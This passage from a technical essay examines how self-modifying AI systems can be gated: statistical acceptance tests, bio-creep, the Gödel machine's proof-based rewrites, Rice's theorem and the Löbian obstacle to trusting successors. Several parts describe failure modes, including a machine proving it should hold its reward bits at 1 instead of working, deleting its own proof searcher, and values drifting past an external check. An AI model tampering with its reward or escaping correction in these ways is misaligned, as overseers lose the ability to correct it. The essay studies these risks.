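| TRUST, margin of 10 points | 5 |
| PACE | 8 |
| TRUST, no margin | 11 |
| SGM, Hoeffding | 13 |

SGM's permitted error rate in the first round was 12.5%, much looser than TRUST's 1%. But with only 40 examples, Hoeffding's inequality can detect only large improvements. At the same error rate, PACE's betting test would have required six wins in the first round, rising to 14 by the thirtieth. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against family-wise control itself.

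The margin explains much of TRUST's advantage. Gao and colleagues varied it on HotpotQA with DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

| Margin (points) | Mean gain (points) | Accepted changes that brought no gain | Largest fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 5 | 4.9 | 0% | 0 |
| 10 | 11.6 | 10% | 0.02 |
| 15 | 11.6 | 58% | 5.3 |

With no margin, TRUST accepted no changes, like the SGM gates in that setting. With a margin of 15 points, it behaved much like the greedy gate, for which 65% of accepted changes brought no gain. The chosen margin of 10 points lies between these extremes, and the theory gives no way to identify it in advance.

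TRUST's formal guarantee is much weaker than its results. On average, it allows 30% of accepted changes to lose 10 points or more each, and the rest to lose almost 10 each. The results were better partly because the test was so small that a candidate had to show a gain to pass, even though the margin allowed a loss. The starting harness also contained deliberate weaknesses, which gave the proposer large improvements to find. For example, one incumbent's instructions told the agent to answer with the first title it saw and ignore everything else.

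PACE's guarantee applies to each candidate separately. PACE uses the betting test described earlier, with a stake of half the current total and a target of 20, so a candidate no better than the incumbent has at most a 5% chance of passing. ZayxShawn states that the guarantee does not cover the whole run.

ZayxShawn also tried limiting the share of bad acceptances across rounds and found it too cautious, because it sometimes missed the one real improvement. TRUST, by contrast, gained more than PACE in all six combinations. Differences between the experiments may explain this. ZayxShawn's experiment had only one large improvement to find, so earlier successes couldn't loosen the gate's thresholds. In TRUST, accepting repairs to a deliberately weakened harness could loosen them, and the margin also made changes easier to accept.

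### Bio-creep

Suppose a gate has a margin of two points and accepts 20 changes that each lose 1.5 points. A system that started at 80 ends at 50. Every change was within the margin, so the gate made no errors. This could happen under any of the three promises, even with a false acceptance rate of zero.

Extra testing can make the problem worse, because a gate with more data accepts more of the small losses it is meant to tolerate. By the Hoeffding formula used earlier, a gate with a 5% false acceptance rate needs about 840,000 comparisons to have a 90% chance of accepting a candidate that loses 1.5 points, but only about 53,000 for a candidate exactly as good as the incumbent. A gate with little data will therefore reject many tolerable losses, because its tests can't establish that they fall within the margin.

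If each new drug only has to be almost as good as the last one approved, drugs can get steadily worse, which medical statisticians call bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, asked whether the same could happen to medical software. The US Food and Drug Administration had proposed letting manufacturers update such software under a procedure approved in advance, without a separate review of each change.

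They simulated a diagnostic program judged by its sensitivity (the share of ill patients it identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). A change was acceptable if neither measure fell by more than five points and at least one rose. They compared several policies:

- Baseline tests each candidate against the original version.
- Reset tests it against the latest approved version.
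- BAC tests it against every version approved so far and limits the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window of time.
- BABR makes the same comparisons but allows more bad approvals if the program has also achieved proven improvements.

BAC can compare a candidate with many versions without dividing its error allowance among them. It starts with the oldest version and stops at the first failure. An unacceptable candidate can therefore be approved only if it passes the first comparison it should fail, and the chance of that is at most the error rate for a single test.

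In one simulation, each proposal was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other. The measure that got worse alternated, so two changes in a row lowered both by 1.25 points. In another, the proposals improved for 15 steps and then alternated between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement. The table gives averages over 50 runs.

| Policy | Changes approved during steady decline | Final sensitivity after steady decline | Final sensitivity after rises and falls |
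|---|---|---|---|
| No changes allowed | 0 | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Baseline | 1.2 | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Reset | 8.9 | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| BAC | 1.0 | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| BABR | 0.9 | 77.7% | 79.9% |

Reset allowed bio-creep and lost about seven points of sensitivity during the steady decline. Baseline prevented this but did poorly when the quality of the proposals rose and fell. Once the program had improved, a candidate much worse than the current version could beat the weak original, so Baseline approved about 42 changes and lost part of the earlier gain. BAC and BABR did well in both simulations.

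Because BAC and BABR are cautious, they gain less from good changes. When every proposal improved both measures by four points, average sensitivity over the run was 75.3% under BAC and 75.7% under BABR, compared with 77.1% under Reset and 79.0% when every change was approved. These are simulations of idealised programs, and most of them assume a patient population that doesn't change.

BAC's guarantee also applies only within its window. It allowed an expected 0.2 bad approvals in a window of about 15 steps, or roughly 2.7 over the 200 steps of the first simulation. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their policies can't control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit. They suggest that human experts could do a thorough review every couple of years, with an automatic policy in between.

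BABR also addresses a weakness in TRUST. TRUST counts every acceptance towards its allowance, so a developer could earn a larger allowance by switching back and forth between two versions that are each acceptable replacements for the other. Changes that bring no gain can then loosen the threshold for a later, harmful one. BABR's allowance grows only when a version proves strictly better than the previous benchmark. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) calls a similar process in law a "cost-lowering" slippery slope, in which one step lowers the cost of the next.

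### Comparing with the original, the latest or the best version

Suppose a system started with a score of 60, rose to 80 and then accepted a change that lowered it to 78.5. The margin is still two points. The lowest score the gate can allow depends on the version it uses for comparison:

| Reference version | Lowest score for the next candidate | Lowest score after 20 more changes |
|---|---|---|
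| Original | 58 | 58 |
| Latest incumbent | 76.5 | 38.5 |
| Best so far | 78 | 78 |

A comparison with the original limits the total loss but doesn't count later gains, so it would let this system lose 20.5 points in one step. A comparison with the latest incumbent would prevent such a sudden fall but allow a gradual one, because it doesn't count earlier losses.

Comparing each candidate with the best version so far prevents both, but the operator must keep old versions and run them again. A stored score isn't enough, because a version may have scored highest on its test only by chance, and a gate that used that score as its standard could reject better candidates for a long time. BAC avoids this by comparing the candidate with each approved version on newly collected patient data.

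Another option is to keep the latest incumbent as the reference but limit the sum of the margins. For example, the kth accepted change could have a margin of 2/[k(k + 1)] points, so that tolerated losses never add up to more than two points. This requires far more comparisons than dividing a risk budget, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the margin. At the same 5% error rate and 90% power, testing a candidate exactly as good as the incumbent takes about 210,000 comparisons for the first change and 640 million for the tenth.

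None of these references protects a property that the test doesn't measure, such as a coding agent's refusal of harmful requests. Each such property needs its own test and limit.

### Gandhi and the murder pills

So far, the standard for judging each change has stayed the same, and only the reference version has moved. Scott Alexander's essay *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012) describes a hypothetical case where the standard moves too. Gandhi would refuse a pill that turned him into a murderer, whatever the payment. But suppose someone offers him a large sum for a pill that weakens his aversion to murder by only 1%. He might accept and put the money to good use. If he is then offered a second pill, he will object to it slightly less.

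Whether Gandhi takes every pill depends on how fast the losses grow. Suppose each pill gives him one unit of benefit and removes 1% of his original aversion. By his original values, the kth pill causes a loss of k/30 units, so he would want to stop after 30. But when he is offered the kth pill, he gives that loss only (101 − k)/100 of its original weight. The loss then seems to him to be k(101 − k)/3,000 units, which never exceeds 0.85, so he takes all 100 pills. By his original values, he has gained 100 units and lost about 168.

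If the harm rises faster with each pill, the gradual change in Gandhi's values makes much less difference. When the kth pill does k/10 units of harm, the original Gandhi would stop after ten pills, and the changing Gandhi stops after 11. Changing the judge's values a little at a time therefore doesn't always lead to disaster, but it does if his aversion to the harm fades before the harm becomes large enough to stop him.

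When bio-creep makes a medical program worse, anyone can compare it with the original on the same test and see the loss. The changed Gandhi could also compare himself with his original self, but he would mind the difference less than his original self would. An external gate with a fixed test is still open to bio-creep. A system that judges changes by its own current values could both accumulate losses and come to mind them less.

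The essay proposes setting a limit in advance. For example, someone who keeps playing a computer game for "ten more minutes" until sunrise could commit early in the evening to stopping at midnight. Midnight is a round number that stands out from the alternatives, which makes it a Schelling point, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. Similarly, Gandhi could decide before taking the first pill that he will never go below 95% of his original aversion.

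One objection is that the later Gandhi has less reason to keep the promise. At 95%, he may see no reason why 94% would be worse. A memorable number makes it harder to argue for a small exception, but it doesn't force him to stop. If nobody else can enforce the limit, the original Gandhi should treat the first offer as an offer of all 100 pills and refuse it. With an enforceable limit of 95%, he could take five pills, gaining five units and losing 0.5 by his original values.

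It is also hard to know where the limit should be, because Gandhi has to choose it before he has any experience of the pills. A limit of 95% may be too low if they turn out to be more dangerous than he thought, or may needlessly prevent him from doing more good with the money if they are harmless. By setting a limit, he also assumes that his original values deserve protection. Someone with an irrational fear might reasonably want to lose it gradually, and a limit based on the original fear would prevent that.

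For a self-modifying system, the operator could set the limit, enforce it from outside and let human reviewers change it as they learn more, much as Feng and colleagues suggest for medical software. But losses can still add up across reviews. If each review allows the system to fall two points below the level set at the previous one, ten reviews allow a fall of 20 points. The reviewers therefore also need to compare the system with the original standard and justify the total change from it.

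## The Gödel machine and proof as a condition of acceptance

A gate can avoid both sampling error and tolerated losses if it accepts only changes that come with a mathematical proof of their benefit. The best-known design of this kind is the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides on rewrites, once it has proved that the rewrite increases its expected utility (Schmidhuber, 2003, *Gödel Machines*). Schmidhuber named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed formal statements that refer to themselves.

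### The parts of the machine

The machine runs for a lifetime of T discrete time steps, and it may or may not know T in advance. Its initial software has two main parts that run side by side. The problem solver interacts with the environment and could be any ordinary learning program, such as one that controls a robot. The proof searcher looks for rewrites worth making.

A utility function defines what counts as worth making. In the standard version it is the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

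u = E[r(now) + … + r(T)].

The designer could choose a different goal, such as good performance in the worst case, as long as it has a formal definition.

The searcher reasons from axioms stored in the software. They describe:

- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the machine's memory from one cycle to the next
- the rewards for particular inputs and the costs of computing and acting
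- whatever the designer knows about how the environment responds, which may be only a set of possible probability distributions
- the initial software itself
- the utility function
- ordinary arithmetic, logic and probability theory.

Schmidhuber points out that software can include a program that prints that same software, so a program can contain its own description.

The searcher runs many small programs that try to write proofs. Such a program can add a line to its proof only by copying an axiom, applying an inference rule to earlier lines, or recording the current contents of some part of memory as an observed fact. These restrictions keep out invalid steps, so the finished proof needs no separate verification. The small program also writes a second program, switchprog, which would carry out the rewrite.

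In the terms used so far, the current software is the incumbent, the software that switchprog would produce is the candidate, and the proof is the certificate. The gate is an instruction called "check", which tests whether the last line of the proof has the required form.

The search proceeds in phases. In phase i, the searcher takes every small program w whose assigned probability P(w) is at least 2⁻ⁱ and runs it for up to 2ⁱ × P(w) steps. Suppose the probability halves with each extra bit of program length. A 10-bit program that needs about a million steps to write its proof will succeed by the 30th phase, after at most roughly 2 billion steps in total. A 100-bit program needing the same number of steps will succeed by the 120th phase, which could take 3 × 10³⁶ steps. Schmidhuber calls this search optimal in the limited sense that the slowdown factor, 1/P(w), doesn't depend on the size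 of the problem. He expects the machine to speed up its searcher by rewriting it, though it has to find the first such rewrite with the original searcher.

### The target theorem

The last line of the proof must be what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁)].

Here s(t₁) is the machine's complete state at time t₁, Env(t₁) is the state of the environment, and switchbit is a single bit of memory that starts at 0. If the bit is 1, switchprog takes over. If it is 0, the current software keeps running and searching for other rewrites. The theorem therefore means that, at time t₁, making this rewrite has higher expected utility than continuing with the current software.

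The time t₁ lies slightly in the future because checking and switching take time. When "check" finds a target theorem and enough time remains before t₁, it sets the bit to 1, waits until t₁ has passed, and starts switchprog. The machine has no other way to set the bit or start switchprog.

A hypothetical machine earns one unit of reward per completed task and has 10,000 cycles left at t₁. Its solver takes 20 cycles per task. The searcher, which runs alongside the solver without slowing it, has found a rewrite that takes 100 cycles to install and cuts the time per task to 10 cycles. According to the environment axioms, tasks arrive at most once every 10 cycles, so no program can complete them at a faster rate.

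With the rewrite, the machine completes 9,900/10 = 990 tasks, compared with 500 if it never changed. The proof also needs an upper limit on what the machine could achieve by waiting, because the current software might find a better rewrite later. Suppose the machine can prove from the searcher's code that finding another rewrite will take at least 300 more cycles. If that rewrite comes after d cycles, the machine completes d/20 tasks before it and at most (10,000 − d)/10 after it, for a total of at most 1,000 − d/20. Since d is at least 300, the total is at most 985. That is less than 990, so the target theorem holds and the machine makes the rewrite now.

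If another rewrite might arrive within 100 cycles, the limit on waiting would be 995 and this argument would fail. The machine would have to find a tighter limit or keep searching, even though the rewrite it has already found would nearly double its output.

The example is easy because it caps how fast any program can work. Without a cap, it is much harder to put a bound on what future searches might find. However, the machine only has to prove which option has the higher utility, without calculating either one. Schmidhuber suggests that doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines could be provably worth the negligible time it takes to install. A change like this can be easier to justify because it leaves later options open and lets the machine reach them sooner.

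### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Schmidhuber proves a "global optimality theorem" about these rewrites. For any formal utility function, if the axioms are consistent, running the current switchprog has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. Not switching leaves open every rewrite that the current software might find later, so a proof that switching is better must account for all of them. A greedy gate, by contrast, could accept a small improvement that blocked a much larger one.

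The same reasoning covers how a rewrite affects later ones. Utility counts all rewards until the end of the machine's life. If a rewrite brought a quick gain but ruined the machine's ability to improve, the machine would accept it only if it could prove that the gain outweighed the loss. The machine can also replace its utility function, but only after proving that the replacement is better according to the present one. In the story of Gandhi and the pills, Gandhi would meet this standard by judging the first pill together with all the later pills it would lead him to take.

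Schmidhuber also describes a relaxed version with ≥ in place of >, which lets the machine accept any change that provably does not lower expected utility. Unlike a gate with a non-inferiority margin, this version doesn't let small losses in whatever the utility function measures add up over successive changes (bio-creep). His example is an agent with an empty fridge at 8.00 pm when the shops close at 8.30. The agent can prove that it should set out now, and can work out the details of the route later.

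The theorem is "global" in a narrower sense than the word suggests. It compares a rewrite with what the current searcher would find, not with every possible program. It leaves out even a far better program if the searcher couldn't find the required proof within the machine's lifetime, so a worse searcher makes the standard easier to meet.

The theorem's conclusion that a rewrite has a higher utility also depends on the theory being sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. Soundness is a stronger assumption than consistency, because a consistent set of axioms can still include false ones. For example, an axiom that it never rains may contradict none of the others, but a robot that relies on it could prove that it should throw away its waterproof cover.

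The Gödel machine misses every useful change that it fails to prove useful. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a program can list, leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine might therefore have to ignore some real improvements even with unlimited computing power. With limited power, it also misses those whose proofs are too long. Schmidhuber replies that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, "then humans cannot do much either".

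Wu and colleagues adopted a lower learning rate for their image classifier because it did better on 25,000 fresh images, without a proof from first principles. A Gödel machine could also use such evidence, by recording the test results as observations and proving that the change has a higher expected utility given those results. But the proof would need an axiom about how the test images relate to the images the system will meet later. A statistical gate relies on the same assumption, and stating it as an axiom doesn't make it more likely to be true.

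### How the machine can decide to stop searching

Searching for proofs uses time that the machine could spend on its tasks. The machine can change how it divides its time or delete the proof searcher altogether, but it must first prove a target theorem for either change.

Suppose 1,000 cycles remain and the machine spends half of them searching. A task takes 10 cycles of the solver's time, no program can do it faster, and any rewrite takes at least 20 cycles to install. If the machine deletes the searcher now, it has 980 cycles left for tasks and completes 98. If it waits d cycles first, it completes at most 98 − d/20, and if it never deletes the searcher and makes no other change, it completes 50. No other rewrite could do better than the deletion, so the machine can prove that it should stop searching.

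The proof again depends on knowing the limit of what further search could achieve. Schmidhuber expects complete deletion only in "uninteresting" environments, such as one where the best policy is to repeat one rewarding action as fast as possible. In a richer environment, the machine may be unable to prove either that another rewrite is coming or that none is. Its initial software then keeps searching, which may waste much of the machine's lifetime.

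Deleting the searcher also leaves the machine unable to correct its own mistakes. If the decision to delete it relied on a false axiom, only an outside operator could restore the earlier version.

### What proof does to a risk budget

If the theory is sound and the hardware works as described, the gate's false acceptance rate is zero. A risk budget then lasts for any number of decisions, and the gate never has to tighten its standard. A proof can take account of a candidate's complete code, so Scrivens's result that a gate with no false acceptances also has no power doesn't apply here.

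The remaining risk is that a premise shared by all the proofs is wrong. As in the earlier case of wholly shared errors, this risk need not grow with the length of the deployment, but a single flaw may invalidate every acceptance.

| Flaw | What can go wrong | Would checking the proof again help? |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory axioms | Every target theorem becomes provable | No |
| A false but consistent axiom | Any proof that uses it may have a false conclusion | No |
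| A utility function that omits something important | A valid proof can support a harmful change | No |
| A bug in the checker | Invalid proofs can pass | Yes, if the second checker doesn't share the bug |
| A random hardware fault | A single invalid proof can pass | Yes |

In standard logic, a contradiction implies every statement. A Gödel machine with contradictory axioms could therefore prove that it should erase itself. The search increases this danger because it favours short programs. If a short program can derive a contradiction, the machine may well find that program before the longer proof of a real improvement.

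A flawed specification can do as much damage even if the reasoning contains no errors. One of Schmidhuber's sample axioms adds 3 to the total reward whenever two specific bits of memory are both 1, on the assumption that only external inputs can change those bits. If the software could write to them, the machine might correctly prove that keeping them at 1 for the rest of its life yields more reward than doing useful work. The reward would then no longer measure what the designer wanted, even though the axiom described it accurately.

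False premises can also enter when the machine records observations as facts. Some parts of memory, such as the counter that tracks which instruction comes next, change while the machine reads them, so a recorded value could already be wrong. Schmidhuber's recording instruction therefore first checks whether reading a piece of memory might change it, and does nothing if so.

Random hardware faults bring back the problem of accumulating errors. Schmidhuber acknowledges that all physical hardware is error-prone, and that a realistic machine could establish statements only with some probability. Suppose each bad candidate has an independent one-in-a-million chance of passing because of a fault. The chance of at least one bad acceptance is about 1% after 10,000 bad candidates and 63% after a million. This is easy to fix by requiring each candidate to pass two checks with independent faults. Each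 bad candidate's chance of passing then falls to one in a trillion, and the total risk from a million bad candidates is at most one in a million.

An operator needs evidence from outside the proofs to find the other flaws. If the hypothetical machine proved that it would complete 990 tasks and then completed 600, either at least one premise is false or the hardware failed. The operator should then suspect every earlier change whose proof used the same premises, and needs stored copies of the older versions to undo those changes. But a faulty utility function wouldn't cause such a shortfall, because the machine would still earn the reward it predicted.

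### Whether undecidability rules out a proof gate

Some critics object that no algorithm can decide whether a program is safe. The objection rests on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that if some programs have a particular property of input-output behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has that property.

The proof uses the halting problem. Suppose a safe program must at least give an answer, and let q be a program known to be safe. For any program M, we can build a new program that runs M and then, if M finishes, behaves exactly like q. The new program is safe if and only if M finishes. An algorithm that identified which programs are safe would therefore also identify which programs finish, which no algorithm can do.

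However, a gate doesn't have to classify every program, because it can reject any that it can't prove safe, including the one just described. Suppose a controller for a medical pump is safe if it never requests a dose above 10 units. No algorithm can recognise all such controllers. But a gate could require every dose request to pass through a final step that replaces any number above 10 with 10. This gate would be sound, and it could accept infinitely many controllers, however complicated their calculations before the final step. But it would reject every safe controller that lacks this step.

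Undecidability therefore makes the gate miss some improvements, but the gate remains sound. Schmidhuber similarly answers that the machine ignores any improvement it can't prove. He adds that Rice's theorem concerns infinite sets of inputs, whereas a real machine encounters a limited number of events in its lifetime. This is of limited help, because even a finite system can have far too many possible states to check one by one.

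Rice's theorem doesn't establish how much power the gate loses in practice. The loss is probably small for a property like the pump's dose limit, which a simple final step can enforce. Nobody has a formal definition of a property like "gives useful answers to vague questions", so it couldn't be proved.

### A claimed conflict between safety and generality

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, a single-author preprint, applies Rice's theorem to self-modification. Let P be the set of safe behaviours, and let Φ be a computable rule that turns each program into its successor. The main theorem about self-modification makes these assumptions:

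- A program that never gives an answer is unsafe, and so is its successor.
- The successor's behaviour depends only on the current program's behaviour, and not on how its code is written.
- At least one safe program has an unsafe successor.

Under these conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next modification preserves the program's status as safe or unsafe. The proof is correct. Keeping that status under Φ is a property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, so Rice's theorem applies directly.

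Gumbau Mezquita then draws a much stronger conclusion, that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, and which is therefore no longer general. An example shows that this doesn't follow. Call a system safe if it answers the input 0 with an even number, and let each successor give the answer to any input y that its predecessor gave to y + 1. This rule satisfies all the assumptions. No algorithm can tell for every safe system whether its successor is safe, because the successor's safety depends on the system's answer to 1, and the system might first run another program that may never finish.

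The theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but a proof about a particular program is still possible. Suppose a system first answers every input y with 2y, and after t modifications answers y with 2(y + t). Each version behaves differently from all the earlier ones, but its answer to 0 is 2t, so one line of algebra proves that every version answers 0 with an even number.

The preprint also concludes that, for every rule that meets the assumptions, no algorithm can tell whether a system known to be safe will remain safe after the next step. One of its examples contradicts this. In that example, a system is safe if it answers every input, but no successor answers any input other than 0. No successor is safe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is always right.

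The preprint's arguments rule out a gate that accepts every safe candidate and no unsafe one. They also apply to a gate that accepts any candidate that passes a finite set of tests. If the test inputs are predictable, a system can pass the tests and fail on every other input, and its successors can do the same at every later stage. Fresh random tests would soon expose such a system, but they could still miss one that failed only on rare inputs.

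A gate that requires proof is different because it can inspect the code. The pump gate inspects a finite program and establishes a limit on the dose for every possible input. This is a counterexample to Gumbau Mezquita's argument that any check that finishes in finite time covers only a limited part of a system's behaviour. The preprint comes close to accepting the counterexample in its discussion of proof-carrying code, where a system must attach a proof of safety before it acts. It describes the checker as fast, and the drawback as the loss of safe actions whose proofs are too long. Gumbau Mezquita also concedes that the theorem on self-modification may not apply if the system is restricted to certain kinds of change.

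Gumbau Mezquita also argues that using one AI system to supervise another leads to an endless regress, because each supervisor needs its own supervisor. The argument assumes that each supervisor is as general as the system below it and also modifies itself. A proof checker needs neither property. Finding a proof may take great ingenuity, but a small program that never changes can check it line by line.

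### Attempts to build one

Nobody appears to have built a complete Gödel machine. Later systems named after it, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Statistical Gödel Machine, use tests instead of proof.

In *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, Muehlhauser (2013) interviewed Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group who was working on an implementation of the Gödel machine. Steunebrink had built Sleight, a virtual machine (a simulated computer) whose programs can inspect and change their own code and variables while they run. Sleight divides its work into very small blocks and can pause between any two, so a program on an ordinary desktop computer has about 50 million opportunities per second to examine itself. Steunebrink regarded this part of the problem as solved. He said a program could easily cripple itself but couldn't crash the virtual machine.

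The project had produced a platform for rewriting code, but the proof-based gate was unfinished. Steunebrink was still encoding a formal description of how Sleight runs programs, for use by a program running on Sleight. Without this description, the searcher has no axioms about its own machine. He also wondered how well existing theorem provers would work, since they usually assume that data stay the same while they reason about them. In a Gödel machine, those data include the prover itself as it runs. He named Löb's theorem, which limits what a formal system can prove about its own reliability, as another possible obstacle.

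Steunebrink was "not too optimistic" about programming a Gödel machine and waiting for it to improve itself. He expected people would have to test and correct such systems as they grew, much as schools do with children.

Milawa, a theorem prover that Jared Davis designed to extend itself, comes closer to a working proof gate, though in a much narrower setting. It starts with a small, simple proof checker and can replace it with a more powerful one after proving that the original rules could also prove anything the new checker accepts. The old checker is the incumbent, the new one is the candidate, and the proof is the certificate, which the incumbent has to approve. Each replacement lets Milawa take larger steps, which shortens its proofs without adding assumptions to the logic.

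Davis and Magnus Myreen then used a separate theorem prover, HOL4, to verify Milawa from the logic down to the machine code. They proved that its logic is sound, that its core program of roughly 2,000 lines follows that logic, and that the software running the program executes it correctly. These results mean that Milawa never accepts a false statement as proved, provided that HOL4 is reliable, the formal model of the processor matches the real one, and the operating system and hardware work properly.

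Milawa's task has an exact specification, because logical rules fully determine which proofs are valid. Its certificates need no utility function or axioms about an environment, which are the parts of a Gödel machine most likely to be wrong. The certificates cover only correctness, so Milawa could replace its checker with an equally correct but slower one, whereas a Gödel machine would have to prove that the replacement was worth making.

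## Trusting a successor that reasons by proof

Milawa can approve a new proof checker by showing that the checker accepts only what the old rules could already prove. If an agent that acts on its proofs replaces itself with a successor (an accepted candidate that will make further decisions of its own), it must also show that those decisions will be good, even though it can't list them in advance.

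In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares (2015) ask how an agent can reason reliably about far more intelligent future versions of itself. The title refers to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who argued that people can't foresee what a much smarter mind will do. An agent that could predict each of its successor's choices could make those choices itself, so it would gain little from the replacement.

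An agent can still know something about its successor without predicting its specific actions. The Alignment Forum's page *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers knew from the way it searched through possible games that it was trying to win, although they couldn't predict its exact moves. In a formal proof, the agent likewise has to reason about "every action the successor takes" without naming any particular action.

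### From "proved safe" to "safe"

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent with a proposer, called the suggester, and a gate, called the verifier. In each situation the agent has a default action, such as doing nothing. The suggester may offer a different action together with a proof, in a formal theory T, that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent takes the suggested action if the proof is valid and the default otherwise. As long as everything T proves is true, the agent never does worse than its default in expectation.

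Now suppose that the suggested action installs a successor of the same design, which checks proofs in a theory T′. The successor's default actions are at least as good as the incumbent's. To justify the change, the incumbent can argue as follows:

1. The successor will take either its default action or one that T′ proves to be at least as good.
2. If T′ proves that an action is at least as good as the default, then it is.
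3. Therefore, whatever the successor does will be at least as good as its default.

The incumbent can prove the first statement by reading the successor's code, and the third follows from the other two. The second statement, that T′ is sound at least for statements of this kind, is the difficult one. The people who built the incumbent assumed the same about T without having to prove it, but the incumbent must prove the second statement using only T.

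### Löb's theorem and the Löbian obstacle

A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules out the obvious choice of letting the successor keep the incumbent's theory (T′ = T).

Let □φ mean "T proves φ". Löb's theorem applies to any theory T that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. If T proves □φ → φ (if φ is provable, then φ is true), then T also proves φ. The proof uses three facts about such theories:

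- If T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- T proves that if □(φ → ψ) and □φ, then □ψ.
- T proves □φ → □□φ.

Gödel's method for constructing statements that refer to themselves provides a statement L that T proves equivalent to □L → φ. The proof then has six steps:

1. T proves L → (□L → φ), by the construction of L.
2. By the first two facts, T proves □L → (□□L → □φ).
3. The third fact gives □L → □□L, so T proves □L → □φ.
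4. By assumption T proves □φ → φ, so it also proves □L → φ.
5. This is equivalent to L, so T proves L, and therefore □L.
6. Steps 4 and 5 together give φ.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where φ is "0 = 1". Then □φ → φ means that T doesn't prove 0 = 1, i.e. that T is consistent. If T proved this, it would also prove 0 = 1. So no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency.

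For the incumbent, φ is the statement that some action b is at least as good as the default. If T proved the second step of the incumbent's argument for every action, it would also prove that every action is at least as good as the default, which, as Fallenstein and Soares point out, would make the default the worst possible policy. Any candidate, however harmful, would then have a valid certificate. If T is consistent and some actions are worse than the default, T can't prove the second step, and the argument fails even for an obviously safe successor.

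In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) call this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. They call agents that approve very similar successors "tiling" agents, because the design repeats like floor tiles. They present technical workarounds, but acknowledge that these only partly solve the underlying problem of how an agent can coherently trust itself.

### A budget of logical strength

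The simplest way around the obstacle is for each agent to trust only successors that use a weaker theory than its own. Let T₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Let Tₙ₊₁ consist of Tₙ plus, for every formula φ, the axiom that for every number k, if Tₙ proves φ(k), then φ(k) is true. An incumbent that uses T₇ can then complete the argument for a successor that uses T₆. Fallenstein and Soares note that such an agent can rewrite itself only seven times before it reaches T₀, which can't justify another rewrite in the same way.

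Logical strength therefore works like a budget for accepted changes. A finite statistical risk budget can cover an endless series of decisions because the shares can become as small as necessary, but each acceptance here uses at least one whole level of logical strength. Rejections use none, whereas every confirmation test in the Statistical Gödel Machine uses part of the risk budget, whatever its result. The logical gate also doesn't become stricter as the levels run out. An agent at T₁ can approve a successor as easily as one at T₇, but an agent at T₀ can't approve any.

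An agent that starts at an infinite level can still make only a limited number of replacements. Its theory could combine all the Tₙ, which would let it approve a successor at any level n. But it would have to choose n at the first replacement, and at most n more replacements could follow. Before the first replacement, it would have time to learn how long the deployment will be.

In practice, the number could be enormous. All the theories Tₙ are consistent if ZFC remains consistent after adding the axiom that a certain very large infinite set (a strongly inaccessible cardinal) exists. An operator who accepts this could start at level 10³⁰ without assuming anything more. Successors would lose little of practical use, since even T₀ is strong enough for almost all ordinary mathematics.

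The more serious problem is that no version can approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does. This matters even if the agent never changes its code, because in Fallenstein and Soares's model, leaving the code alone also counts as choosing a successor. An agent would therefore use up a level each time it justified its own continued operation by proof.

### The procrastination paradox

Adding axioms that let the agent trust its own theory can fail as a remedy, because the agent may then put off its goal forever. Fallenstein and Soares show this with an agent whose only goal is that someone or something presses a certain button, no matter when. At each step, the agent can press the button or leave everything as it is. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or find an argument that the button will still be pressed later. It concludes that the goal will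 be met either way, so waiting is acceptable. Every later version reasons the same way, and none of them ever presses the button.

This is the procrastination paradox. Each step of the reasoning seems plausible, but every version leaves the button to its successor, so none presses it. An agent that uses ordinary ZFC can't prove that its successor's reasoning is sound, so it can't justify waiting and presses the button itself. With descending trust, an agent that starts at T₇ can put the task off at most seven times. The paradox also depends on an unlimited horizon, because with a fixed deadline the last version before it would have no successor to rely on.

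The paradox makes self-trust harder to repair. According to *a simple model of the loebstacle*, the strongest repairs lead to contradictions, while weaker ones can lead to endless procrastination. A good solution has to let an agent approve a safe successor without letting it assume the successor will do the agent's own job.

### Chains with no last theory

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also proposed an infinite chain of theories, known as the waterfall. Each theory adds to basic arithmetic the assumption that whatever the next theory proves is true. The definition is circular because there is no last theory to start from. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* describes a proof by Will Sawin that exactly one sequence of theories satisfies the definition.

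The waterfall allows unlimited successors, but its theories are unsound, though consistent, as Fallenstein points out in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*. Agents using the waterfall also succumb to the procrastination paradox, according to *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, an online post written after a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

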